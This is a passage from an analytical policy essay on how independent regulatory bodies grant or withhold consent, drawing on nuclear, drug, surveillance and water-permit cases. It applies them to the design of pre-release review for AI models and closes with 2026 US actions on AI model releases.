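The refusal rate does, however, limit how many dangerous proposals the body can stop by refusing them. If 1% of proposals are dangerous and the body refuses 0.2% of all proposals, refusals stop at most a fifth of the dangerous ones, even if every refusal is right. In the worked example of AI releases, 4 of the 89.5 models that developers submitted were dangerous. A body that refused as rarely as the British commissioners would stop at most about 4% of those by refusing, so any protection it gave the public would have to come mostly from changes and withdrawals. A refusal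 rate is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how common dangerous proposals are.

Changes made during review are the best evidence for the first two explanations. To assess them, an outsider would need the original proposal, the approved version, and some record of who asked for each change. A condition is a real constraint only if the applicant would not have adopted it anyway. The Hunterston B restarts meet this standard fairly well on timing, because ONR's review ran far past EDF's target date, but less clearly on the running periods, which EDF proposed itself. The German biodiversity conditions plainly came from UBA.

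The communications data figures would be more informative if IPCO recorded why each of the 8,558 applications was withdrawn and how many of the returned ones were resubmitted and approved.

A count of decisions leaves out proposals that were never submitted. One rough check for these is to compare the number of applications before and after the consent requirement began. British authorities obtained 2,795 interception warrants in 2014, before the double lock existed, and 3,058 in 2024. The rise suggests that the new check did not deter many weak requests, but the evidence is weak because crime and technology also changed. Reading a sample of old and new applications would be a better test.

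To tell a careful body from a rubber stamp, someone has to re-examine what it approved. An auditor could give a random sample of approved applications to a second panel that does not know the outcome. If the second panel would have refused 5% of them and the first refused 0.2% of all applications, the first is probably too lenient, though the second may be too strict. The disputed cases would show which. The auditor could also mix in invented applications with known faults, and compare reviewers with each other. If one reviewer returns a tenth of similar applications and another returns none, the outcome depends partly on who reads the file.

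Harm after approval is the most direct test, but it appears late and is often hard to see. People under surveillance usually don't know about it, so they can't complain. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024 and generally found good compliance, but an authority can comply with every term of a warrant that the commissioner should have refused. Drug regulators have better data, since doctors report side effects and further trials may show that a drug does not work. For AI models, the equivalent would be records of incidents after release and new evaluations of models the body had already approved. The new evaluations matter more where a single failure could be catastrophic, because a clean record over a few releases is very weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

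## What makes the body independent, and who may overrule it?

A consenting body may approve nearly everything partly because its members fear what would happen to them if they refused. Legislators try to remove that fear by making the body independent, which takes several protections. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, in the Breakthrough Journal, describes how Congress built some of them into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five members license civilian reactors in the United States.

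| Protection | What it guards against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared appointment | One politician filling the body with allies | The president nominates NRC commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and at most three may belong to one party |
| Fixed, staggered terms | A new government replacing everyone at once | NRC commissioners serve five years, and their terms end at different times |
| Limits on removal | Dismissal as punishment for a refusal | The Atomic Energy Act lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
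| Its own budget | Cuts that leave the body unable to do its work | The NRC lacks this, because the president's budget office must approve its budget |
| Its own experts and access to tests | Reliance on the applicant's account | The British nuclear regulator's advisers predicted brick cracking at Hunterston B for themselves |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Members judging projects they stand to gain from | American research boards bar members from reviewing studies in which they have an interest |

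The list leaves out, for example, the power to defend a refusal in court, which Germany's environment agency lacks. Pressure can also come from inside the agency. In 2011 four NRC commissioners complained to President Obama's chief of staff that their chairman was intimidating the agency's staff and its expert safety committee.

### How separate the reviewer has to be

The Court of Justice of the European Union set a demanding test of independence in its *Judgment in Case C-746/18 H. K. v Prokuratuur* (2021). The case arose from a theft prosecution in Estonia, where the law let the public prosecutor's office authorise investigators' access to phone records showing whom a person had called, when and from where.

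EU law requires a court or an independent administrative body to review such requests beforehand. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the reviewer must be a third party to the authority making the request and free from any external influence. In criminal cases, it must also take no part in the investigation and be neutral between the parties.

The judges held that Estonian prosecutors were not independent enough to approve access to the data, because the same office directed the investigation and would later argue the case in court. The prosecutors' legal duty to act independently and to look for evidence both for and against the suspect was not enough. The judges also rejected later review by a court as a substitute, since the investigators would already have seen the data. Review may follow access only in urgent cases, and then it must happen quickly.

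The ruling covers access to communications data, so it does not bind anyone designing a regulator for reactors or AI. But its standard of independence is stricter than many existing arrangements meet. A university's research board would probably fail it, since the board belongs to the institution whose study it reviews. So would a ministry that reviewed AI models while also promoting the industry, even if the law strictly required its officials to be objective.

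### The president's power to fire commissioners

In the United States, it is now very hard to protect the members of a federal consenting body from dismissal. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The president alleged none of these and told the commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

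The Supreme Court upheld that same statute in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three and overruled what remained of the older case. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone exercising it.

The Court did not fully define executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that the majority treated carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as an exercise of that power. A board that could forbid a company to release an AI model would almost certainly be doing that, so a president could fire its members for refusing consent. The majority left open whether Congress could protect officials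 who exercise "no part of the executive power", and a purely advisory committee might qualify. Congress therefore probably cannot give a new AI body both a veto and members who are protected from removal.

The Court did protect the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in a separate case the same day. It relied on the bank's distinct historical tradition, which a new AI board could not claim.

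A board that checked only other government departments would not act against private parties, so its position is less certain. But the majority's historical reasoning weighs against it. Most early American states had governors who could act only with a council's consent, and the majority held that the Constitution's framers deliberately rejected that model.

Congress can still require Senate confirmation of members, set a quorum, or require more than a simple majority for decisions. Suppose an AI board had five members, at most three from the president's party, and needed four votes to approve a release. If the president fired the two opposition members, the remaining three could not approve anything until the Senate confirmed a replacement. That would discourage a president who wanted quick approvals from firing them, unless the silence rule treated no answer as consent.

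The same rule would let a president block all releases by firing two members. The Congressional Research Service warns that such procedures may leave an agency slow or unable to act. The NRC has some experience of this, because it needs three votes for any action, and when only three commissioners are in office, one can block a measure by not voting.

*Slaughter* is about the federal Constitution. A state could still protect the members of its own AI board from removal if its constitution allowed it, and other countries have their own rules.

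### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

Before *Slaughter*, the White House had already taken a good deal of control over the NRC without changing its formal power to license reactors. In February 2025 the president ordered independent agencies to submit significant draft rules for White House review. NPR (2025) reported in May that the reviewers might edit the NRC's safety rules. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, found that the public now sees a draft only once the commission and the reviewing office agree on it. If they cannot agree, the president decides.

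Only the commissioners can issue a reactor licence, but they may not withhold one from a reactor that meets the requirements. Whoever sets the requirements therefore controls much of the licensing.

On 23 May 2025 the president signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which criticised the NRC for guarding against "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost. The order required the agency to revise all its regulations, decide on new reactors within 18 months, and reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation does some harm. It also required a shorter review for designs that the energy or defence department had already tested.

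Three weeks later the White House emailed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, to say that his position was terminated. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* noted that no president had fired a commissioner since the agency was created in 1975. A White House spokeswoman, quoted in NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), said organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction."

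Congress separated the NRC from the agency promoting nuclear power so that no single body would both promote and regulate it. Three serving officials told Camacho anonymously that the commission now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. If that is right, the department that promotes nuclear power can now veto the regulator's major decisions. Two Energy Department officials said the department's representative at the NRC had not told commissioners how to vote on any particular matter.

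The agency has also lost staff and may lose some outside advice. More than a tenth of its staff left in the first year, and commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the losses were among the most senior and experienced, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. In November 2026 the NRC published a rule narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert committee that reviews reactor designs. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the commission would no longer have to send licence renewal applications to the committee. The committee would also lose its right to propose new rules and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

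The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the changes, saying in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) that the committee's new role "focuses that expertise where it matters most". The agency also says it still reviews every commercial design independently, even when applicants reuse government test data.

Stein argues that the NRC was never fully independent, because presidents have always chosen commissioners partly for their policies and Congress has forced the agency to revoke policies that lawmakers disliked. Stein puts more weight on the separation between commissioners, staff and expert committee. Stein's point that politics influenced the NRC before 2025 is reasonable, but staff cuts and the narrower committee weaken the layers Stein relies on.

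The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that an accident is now more likely unless others make up for the loss of the commission's independence. Courts can still enforce the NRC's statutory duty to ensure adequate protection, though usually only after it has issued a licence. Insurers can charge more to operators that analyse their risks poorly. Neither this essay nor Camacho's account identifies a reactor that the commission licensed against its own judgement. The public orders are strong evidence of White House control over the rules, but there is much less evidence about individual licences.

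### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can also lose its independence by handing its work to the company it checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work. At Boeing these employees belonged to a unit that the FAA supervised, but Boeing selected, paid and managed them.

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could trigger the software repeatedly, as happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

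The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and so did not fully understand what the software could do. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some of the employees acting for the agency had known of problems and not reported them.

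The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did this work said they perceived undue pressure. The FAA was also partly at fault, because its managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

As well as delegation, investigators blamed the crashes on the design, the pilots' lack of information about MCAS and, in the Lion Air case, poor maintenance. Delegation removed a check that should have caught some of these faults, because the people closest to the design had their careers at the company.

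Congress kept the system of delegation but tightened it in December 2020. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The FAA must also examine critical safety assumptions itself before delegating the related findings. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking of staff for layoffs. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks.

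### Reviewers paid by the firms they review

Companies often pay for their own review, but it matters more whether they can also choose the reviewer. A medical device maker in the EU selects and pays its notified body, so a notified body known to be strict may lose customers. A reactor developer pays the NRC by the hour but cannot take its application elsewhere. In a 2025 order, the president objected to the opposite problem, that long reviews bring in more fees, and told the agency to cap the fees. A cap removes the reward for delay, but it may also give reviewers a reason to stop before they have settled a difficult safety question.

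The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

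Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories later polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the auditors' pay. It does show that auditors who seem unreliable can become much more truthful without being replaced. Some proposals would rely on licensed private verifiers to check AI developers. These verifiers would need similar rules if the developers paid them.

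### Three ways to overrule a refusal

Even a well-protected body makes mistakes, so legislators have to decide who may correct them.

| Kind of override | What the reviewer decides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political override | Whether another public interest outweighs the danger | The committee that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act | The politicians may want the project for themselves |
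| Appeal on the merits | Whether the refusal was right | A British minister asks the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconsider a refused warrant | The second reviewer needs as much expertise as the first |
| Court review of legality | Whether the body kept within the law | The Braunschweig rulings on German pesticides | Judges may be slow, and may be unable to assess the science |

These powers can overlap. The judges in Braunschweig decided only which dangers the agency could legally consider, but their ruling settled what happened to the products. A refused applicant can usually appeal, but people who object to an approval often cannot. The three residents of Tahiti, for example, could not get a court to examine the decision that let French nuclear tests continue.

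An override can improve on an absolute veto if whoever holds it judges well. In the worked example of AI releases, the veto stopped 3 dangerous releases and 8.55 safe ones. If a minister reverses half of the mistaken refusals and a tenth of the correct ones, the remaining refusals stop 2.7 dangerous releases and 4.275 safe ones. The absolute veto is then better only if a dangerous release does more than 14.25 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. As with advice, the gain disappears if the minister cannot tell which refusals are mistaken.

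### The Endangered Species Committee

The American committee that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act is nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can allow a project that threatens a species with extinction. It consists of six senior federal officials and one person from each affected state.

The ordinary test for an exemption is hard to pass. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the committee must find that the project has no reasonable alternative that would spare the species. It must also find that the project's benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, that the project matters regionally or nationally, and that the applicant acted in good faith. Any exemption must include measures to limit the damage. The committee granted two exemptions under this test, in 1979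 and 1992.

The committee granted no exemptions in 2025. On 31 March 2026 it voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. Greene (2026) reported that this was the third exemption in nearly fifty years. It was also the first on national security grounds. The committee must grant an exemption if the defence secretary finds that national security requires it, but the Act does not make clear whether the ordinary tests still apply in such cases.

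The defence secretary argued that lawsuits over endangered species threatened to halt drilling, which would disrupt military operations and benefit Iran and Russia. No wildlife official had stopped the drilling. In 2025 the fisheries service found that drilling could jeopardise the Rice's whale, of which it estimated 51 remained, unless companies took precautions such as avoiding collisions. The companies had been following those conditions. The exemption freed them from the Act's requirements for existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, although some older protective measures still apply.

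No court has yet agreed to examine the defence secretary's finding. In June a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a lawsuit over the 2025 wildlife opinion because the exemption had made it irrelevant (Mondaq, *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision*, 2026). A Washington court then held that only appeals courts could review the exemption, and also dismissed the challenge to the security finding (RTTNews, *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling*, 2026).

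Environmental groups had already gone to an appeals court but later withdrew. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that the remaining challengers in that court are oil and gas interests. They dispute whether the committee may attach protective conditions to an exemption at all. The court will hear their case on 6 January 2027. The environmental groups can still appeal against the Washington ruling.

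### Is it legitimate for unelected experts to hold a veto?

A veto lets unelected people stop what an elected government or a lawful business wants to do. The Supreme Court raised a version of this objection in *Slaughter*. The majority argued that voters know whom to blame when one president is in charge, and that dividing the power among several officers tends to hide mistakes. It added that agencies freed from the president often just become more obedient to Congress.

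Another complaint is that specialists give too much weight to the danger they study. The president's order on the NRC makes this complaint about radiation, and German pesticide manufacturers make it about the environment agency. The complaint has some merit, since a body responsible only for safety has little reason to consider what is lost when it refuses a product. But the legislature can limit the problem by setting the standard itself, including how much risk is acceptable, and leaving the body to judge whether a particular product meets it. Elected politicians then make the value judgment, though experts will still have some discretion when the evidence is uncertain.

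An open override answers more of the objection. A minister may allow the release despite the body's refusal, but must do so publicly, give reasons and take responsibility. Voters then know whom to blame, and the refusal stands unless a named politician acts. If the body could only advise, the deciding party could go ahead without any politician acting.

In the United States, such an override might even be more transparent than the current arrangement. A president who can fire a board's members at will can get a refusal reversed by replacing them, without giving any reasons about the product. A president with a formal override could still fire members but would have less need to.

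The Gulf exemption shows why publicity is not enough. The officials voted publicly and gave a reason, so voters know whom to hold responsible. But the committee did not have to weigh the whales against the oil once the defence secretary had made the finding, and no court has tested whether that finding was sound. A better law would state the permitted grounds for an override, require evidence for them, set an expiry date and let the people at risk challenge it in court. For AI models whose weights a developer plans to publish, the law should also delay the override long enough for a judge to hear the case, because no one could recall the copies after release.

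## What happens if the body is slow or says nothing?

A consenting body may also give no answer because it has too few staff, lacks evidence or does not want to be responsible for a decision. The law's rule on silence then determines what happens to the product, and it probably affects the strength of a veto more than any other clause. Under the American research rule, silence counts as refusal. Other laws treat silence as consent, which German pesticide manufacturers want for late decisions on their products. Some laws let the applicant challenge the delay in court.

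The body can stop a project by doing nothing if its silence counts as refusal, but if silence counts as consent, it has to finish every review and make any objection in time. Diplomats use the second rule deliberately. Under NATO's silence procedure, a draft text passes unless a member objects by the deadline, and a member that would be alone in objecting may keep quiet to avoid looking obstructive.

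### The cost of an unread file

In the worked example of AI releases, developers submitted 4 dangerous models and 85.5 safe ones, and the body reviewed them all. Suppose instead that the body is short of staff and misses the deadline on a random fifth of them.

| | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Every file reviewed in time | 3 | 8.55 |
| A fifth unread, silence counts as consent | 2.4 | 6.84 |
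| A fifth unread, silence counts as refusal | 3.2 | 23.94 |

Treating silence as refusal blocks another 0.8 dangerous models and 17.1 safe ones. If those refusals were final, the stricter rule would be better only if releasing a dangerous model did more than about 21 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

Usually, though, an unread file stays pending. If the body eventually reviews the late files, it stops 0.6 of the 0.8 dangerous models and 1.71 of the safe ones, and the other 15.39 safe models come out late. If a late release is a tenth as bad as a blocked one, the break-even ratio falls to about 5.4.

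The unread files are also unlikely to be a random fifth, since the hardest ones take longest to review. If they included two of the four dangerous models, a body whose silence counted as consent would stop only 1.5 of the four on average. Developers could make this worse by submitting enormous files or submitting when the body is busiest.

If silence counts as refusal, the body can block a release without giving reasons, which leaves a court little to review. A timid body can also avoid blame by leaving difficult applications undecided.

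### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

American drug law has at different times treated the regulator's silence as approval and as refusal. Under the 1938 Act, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days, as Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* explains.

On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug was on sale in some two dozen countries, and West Germans could buy it without a prescription. The historian Warsh (2018) writes that the application contained glowing reports from Europe, so the FDA treated it as routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey, who had worked there for a month.

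Kelsey, working with a chemist and a pharmacologist, thought the evidence of safety inadequate and told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which was neither an approval nor a refusal. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, this reset the clock to 60 days. Merrell sent more material, which Kelsey still found lacking, and each resubmission started a new 60-day count. Within days of the first letter, Merrell's Joseph Murray telephoned to ask what was going on.

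FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that about a year after Kelsey first objected, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to clusters of severe birth defects. Merrell never brought the drug to the American market. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the number of German babies harmed at more than 2,500, compared with 17 cases in the United States. The American cases show that keeping a product off the market does not prevent every exposure to it.

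The 1938 rule worked here because one reviewer found fault with the file before each deadline. Warsh told Scientific American that in those days "everything just kind of got passed." If Kelsey had been ill for two months, or a colleague had trusted the European reports, thalidomide would have become legal without anyone at the FDA deciding that it was safe. The agency was also lucky that the law let it declare a file incomplete as often as it liked. If the law had allowed only one 60-day period, Kelsey would have had to object formally by the end of it, before anyone had linked the drug to birth defects.

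The near miss helped bring about the Drug Amendments of 1962. Since then a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval, so an unanswered application keeps the drug off the market. This gave reviewers more time, but it also meant that a slow review could delay patients' access to a good drug.

### What deadlines do to the quality of a review

By 1991 the average FDA review of a new drug took 33 months. Congress then made drug companies pay fees to help fund the reviews, and in return the FDA promised to meet target dates. In 1997 it cut the target for standard applications to 10 months and kept 6 months for priority ones. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average had fallen to 19 months by 2001. The FDA aimed to meet the targets for 90% of new drugs, but no law required it to, and a drug could not go on sale just because the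 FDA had missed its target date.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two medical colleagues, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examines how review deadlines affect drug safety. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used approval times for all new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that many approvals came just before the deadline.

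Drugs approved in the two months before the deadline had a four- to five-fold higher rate of withdrawal or serious safety warnings than drugs approved at other times, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*. The drugs approved just before the deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the diabetes drug Rezulin, withdrawn in 2000 because it damaged the liver.

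Drugs approved just before the deadline had a worse record afterwards than drugs that overran it. The more likely explanation is that reviewers short of time gave some drugs the benefit of the doubt, though a drug that overran may also have had better data by the end. If the cause were that difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more trouble afterwards, the drugs that overran should have had the worst record. The FDA disputed the data behind the study, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

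Reviewers in this study who missed the deadline faced complaints, but the drug stayed off the market. If complaints alone can push reviewers into hurried approvals, a law that sets a short deadline and treats silence as consent would put them under much more pressure. It would also make hurried refusals more tempting, since refusing would be the only way to gain time.

### Water certificates and the one-year limit

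Under Section 401 of the US Clean Water Act, a federal agency cannot license a dam, pipeline or other project that may discharge into a state's waters if the state refuses to certify that the discharge will meet water quality requirements. The state's silence counts as consent. Some Native American tribes have the same power as states. New York regulators used this power to reject a pipeline in 2017 because they found too little protection for hundreds of streams and wetlands, according to The Independent's *EPA proposes limiting power of states and tribes to block major projects*.

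A state that fails to act within "a reasonable period of time (which shall not exceed one year)" loses its say over that application, and the federal agency may go ahead. Congress added this waiver to stop states from blocking federal licences by delay.

States and applicants avoided the one-year deadline by having the applicant withdraw its request before the year ran out and submit it again. They treated the new submission as starting a new year. An applicant had good reason to cooperate if the alternative was a refusal.

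The most extreme case, *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2019), concerned a series of old dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. The dams' licence expired in 2006, and their owner, PacifiCorp, kept running them on annual interim licences while it sought a new one. It asked both states for certificates that year. In a 2010 settlement meant to lead to the removal of the lower dams, PacifiCorp and the states agreed to put the reviews on hold. Each year the company sent a one-page letter that withdrew its request and resubmitted it unchanged.

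The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had no part in the settlement. In 2012 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the dams, to declare that the states had lost their power. FERC refused because it considered every resubmission a new request. In January 2019 the court held that the resubmissions were not new requests, that the states' "deliberate and contractual idleness" was a failure to act, and that both states had waived their power. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2019, as Troutman's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case* reports.

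The practice went well beyond the Klamath. When the parties filed their briefs, 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certificate, and four of those had been waiting for more than ten years.

The delay in this case did not protect the river, because the dams kept operating without meeting modern environmental standards. It was the people downstream who wanted the deadline enforced. When an independent body must consent to renewing something that already exists, the danger can continue while the body fails to decide, so the law also has to specify what the operator may do in the meantime.

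The court did not decide how different a resubmitted request must be to start a new one-year period, or what happens when an applicant replaces its request with a completely new one. States also had other ways to gain time. Nossaman's *EPA Proposes Limitations To States' Clean Water Act Section 401 Permitting Power* (2026) mentions refusals "without prejudice", which invite the applicant to try again, and automatic extensions for public notice, natural disasters and government closures.

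### The 2026 changes to section 401

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewritten its rules on these certificates three times since 2020. The 2020 rule started the review period when the state received the request and allowed no pauses. A 2023 rule gave states more leeway. On 2 December 2026 the EPA (2026) announced a third rule, which bars states from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit requests, and sets one checklist of the information needed to begin a review. The new rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so the 2023 regulations are still in effect, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026).

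The statute itself changed a day later, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*, a guide by the law firm Hunton, describes the new terms. States generally have one year to decide, or nine months for interstate power lines and some gas projects. A state that doesn't respond in time still waives its power, and nobody can challenge the waiver in court. A state may refuse only if there is "clear and convincing evidence" that no change or reasonable condition would make the project comply, or if the application is still incomplete after the applicant has been notified and given a chance to fix it.

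A state therefore cannot refuse just because it is still unsure when the year ends. The deadline and the burden of proof both favour the applicant. So does access to the courts, since a developer can sue over a refusal but people living downstream cannot sue over a state's silence.

Supporters of the change had a legitimate complaint. Breakthrough Journal's *The Unmistakable Need for BAAJA's Clean Water Act 401 Reform* argues that disputes had stretched the one-year limit over many years and let hostile states in effect veto power lines that would carry clean energy. Seventeen state attorneys general objected in November that the bill would weaken protections for their waters. In reply, C2ES Action (2026), which backed the bill, published a legal memorandum calling the new standards of evidence, which no state has yet had to meet, "by no means insurmountable."

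### Sending the delay to a court

The same Act uses a different remedy when federal agencies are late. A project's sponsor can sue if an agency misses the deadline for an environmental review, or if a consultation on endangered species runs past 145 days without the sponsor's written approval. In the species cases, the sponsor asks the court to compel the agency to act. National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* adds that sponsors of some energy projects can sue over a permit more than 60 days late if the delay is part of a pattern of unequal treatment.

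A court could order a slow body to decide while leaving it free to refuse consent. This would force an answer without treating silence as consent, and it would give the body a reason to speed up without the risk that a dangerous product is released by default. But litigation can take longer than the review, so for a product with a short commercial life, the law would need a judge who can rule in days.

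### Designing the clock

The simplest way to protect a review from a short deadline is to stop the clock while evidence is missing. Kelsey's findings had nearly this effect, and the EU's medicines authorities do not start counting until the file is complete. However, a body may keep asking for more evidence to avoid deciding. A law could require it to list everything missing in one early request, and let the applicant insist on a decision on the file as it stands. The new section 401 offers a useful variant by making a persistent gap in the evidence a ground for refusal.

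An extension is cruder but easier to police. The body could take one extension of fixed length if it published its reasons. If it needed the extension for most applications, legislators would know that the deadline was too short or that the body had too few staff. The long review of Reactor 3 at Hunterston B suggests that one extension will not always be enough. If silence had counted as consent there, the British nuclear regulator would have had to choose, before finishing its review, between refusing the case and letting the reactor restart.

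Time-limited consent, like the short running permissions at Hunterston, makes an early decision less risky because the body can review it later. Under the 2026 Act, by contrast, agencies may no longer revoke or reopen federal permits except in a few circumstances. A body that must decide by a deadline and can't revisit its decision ought to be more cautious, because each mistaken approval does more harm.

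For an AI model offered as an online service, a consenting body could first agree to a release to a limited group, then to a six-month release to everyone. If silence at renewal meant refusal, a late body would cut off every user, so it would be under intense pressure to renew without proper review. A short automatic extension would be more sensible, provided the first release required explicit consent. These measures don't help once a developer has published the model's weights.

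Most late decisions are caused by a shortage of reviewers, which funding tied to workload addresses. Fees let the FDA hire reviewers, although critics said they made it too dependent on the companies it regulated. Carpenter and his colleagues wanted to keep the funding but reduce the pressure to hurry. Psychiatric Times quotes their argument that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews as efficient without adding to the risk.

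Current AI proposals, in bills and elsewhere, mention review periods of 30, 45 and 60 to 90 days. These are short compared with the FDA's six to ten months or the 210 days for a medicine in a device, because a frontier model may be obsolete within a year and a long review would use up much of its useful life. How short they are in practice depends on how many staff the body has. If, hypothetically, a proper evaluation took 600 person-days, 20 people would need 30 days to finish it and 10 people would need 60.

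| Period | Working days | Staff needed for one review | Staff needed for three at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21 | 29 | 86 |
| 45 days | 32 | 19 | 57 |
| 60 days | 43 | 14 | 42 |
| 90 days | 64 | 10 | 29 |

The figures assume that the work can be divided neatly among staff, but often it cannot, because some tests depend on the results of earlier ones. Developers also tend to release models close together, so the last column is probably more realistic. If a legislature sets a 30-day deadline without funding the staff to meet it, the rule for missed deadlines will in effect decide applications that nobody has read.

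A 30-day limit could still work if the body had access to the model during training, so that it already knew what to look for when the clock started. Silence would have to count as refusal, at least for a first release and for any publication of weights, and a judge would need the power to order a late body to decide. If silence counted as consent, 30 days would give reviewers half the time Kelsey had for a first reading. Reviewers would also need the right to send a file back as incomplete, which kept thalidomide off the American market.

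## Does the release of an AI model need anyone's consent today?

In the United States and the EU, a company may release a frontier model without prior approval from any public body. China requires a regulator's clearance before a public launch, but that regulator is part of the government. In June 2026 the US government took two new models out of use and held back a third, although no statute requires its consent for a model's release.

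### From talk of drug-style review to a voluntary order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The National Law Review reports that by early May the administration was considering a rule that would require government clearance before certain frontier models could be released. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, publicly compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs.

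A review like the FDA's would have required binding consent, but the draft order that leaked later that month was much weaker. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme that would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, with a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had already invited company executives to the ceremony. That day he postponed the signing, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. According to the Washington Post, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the presidential adviser David Sacks had each spoken to him since the previous evening.

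On 2 June Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which cuts the access period to at most 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures how well they can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so a general release could come even later.

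The order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can skip the process, or release the model after 30 days whatever officials think of it. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

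Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad.

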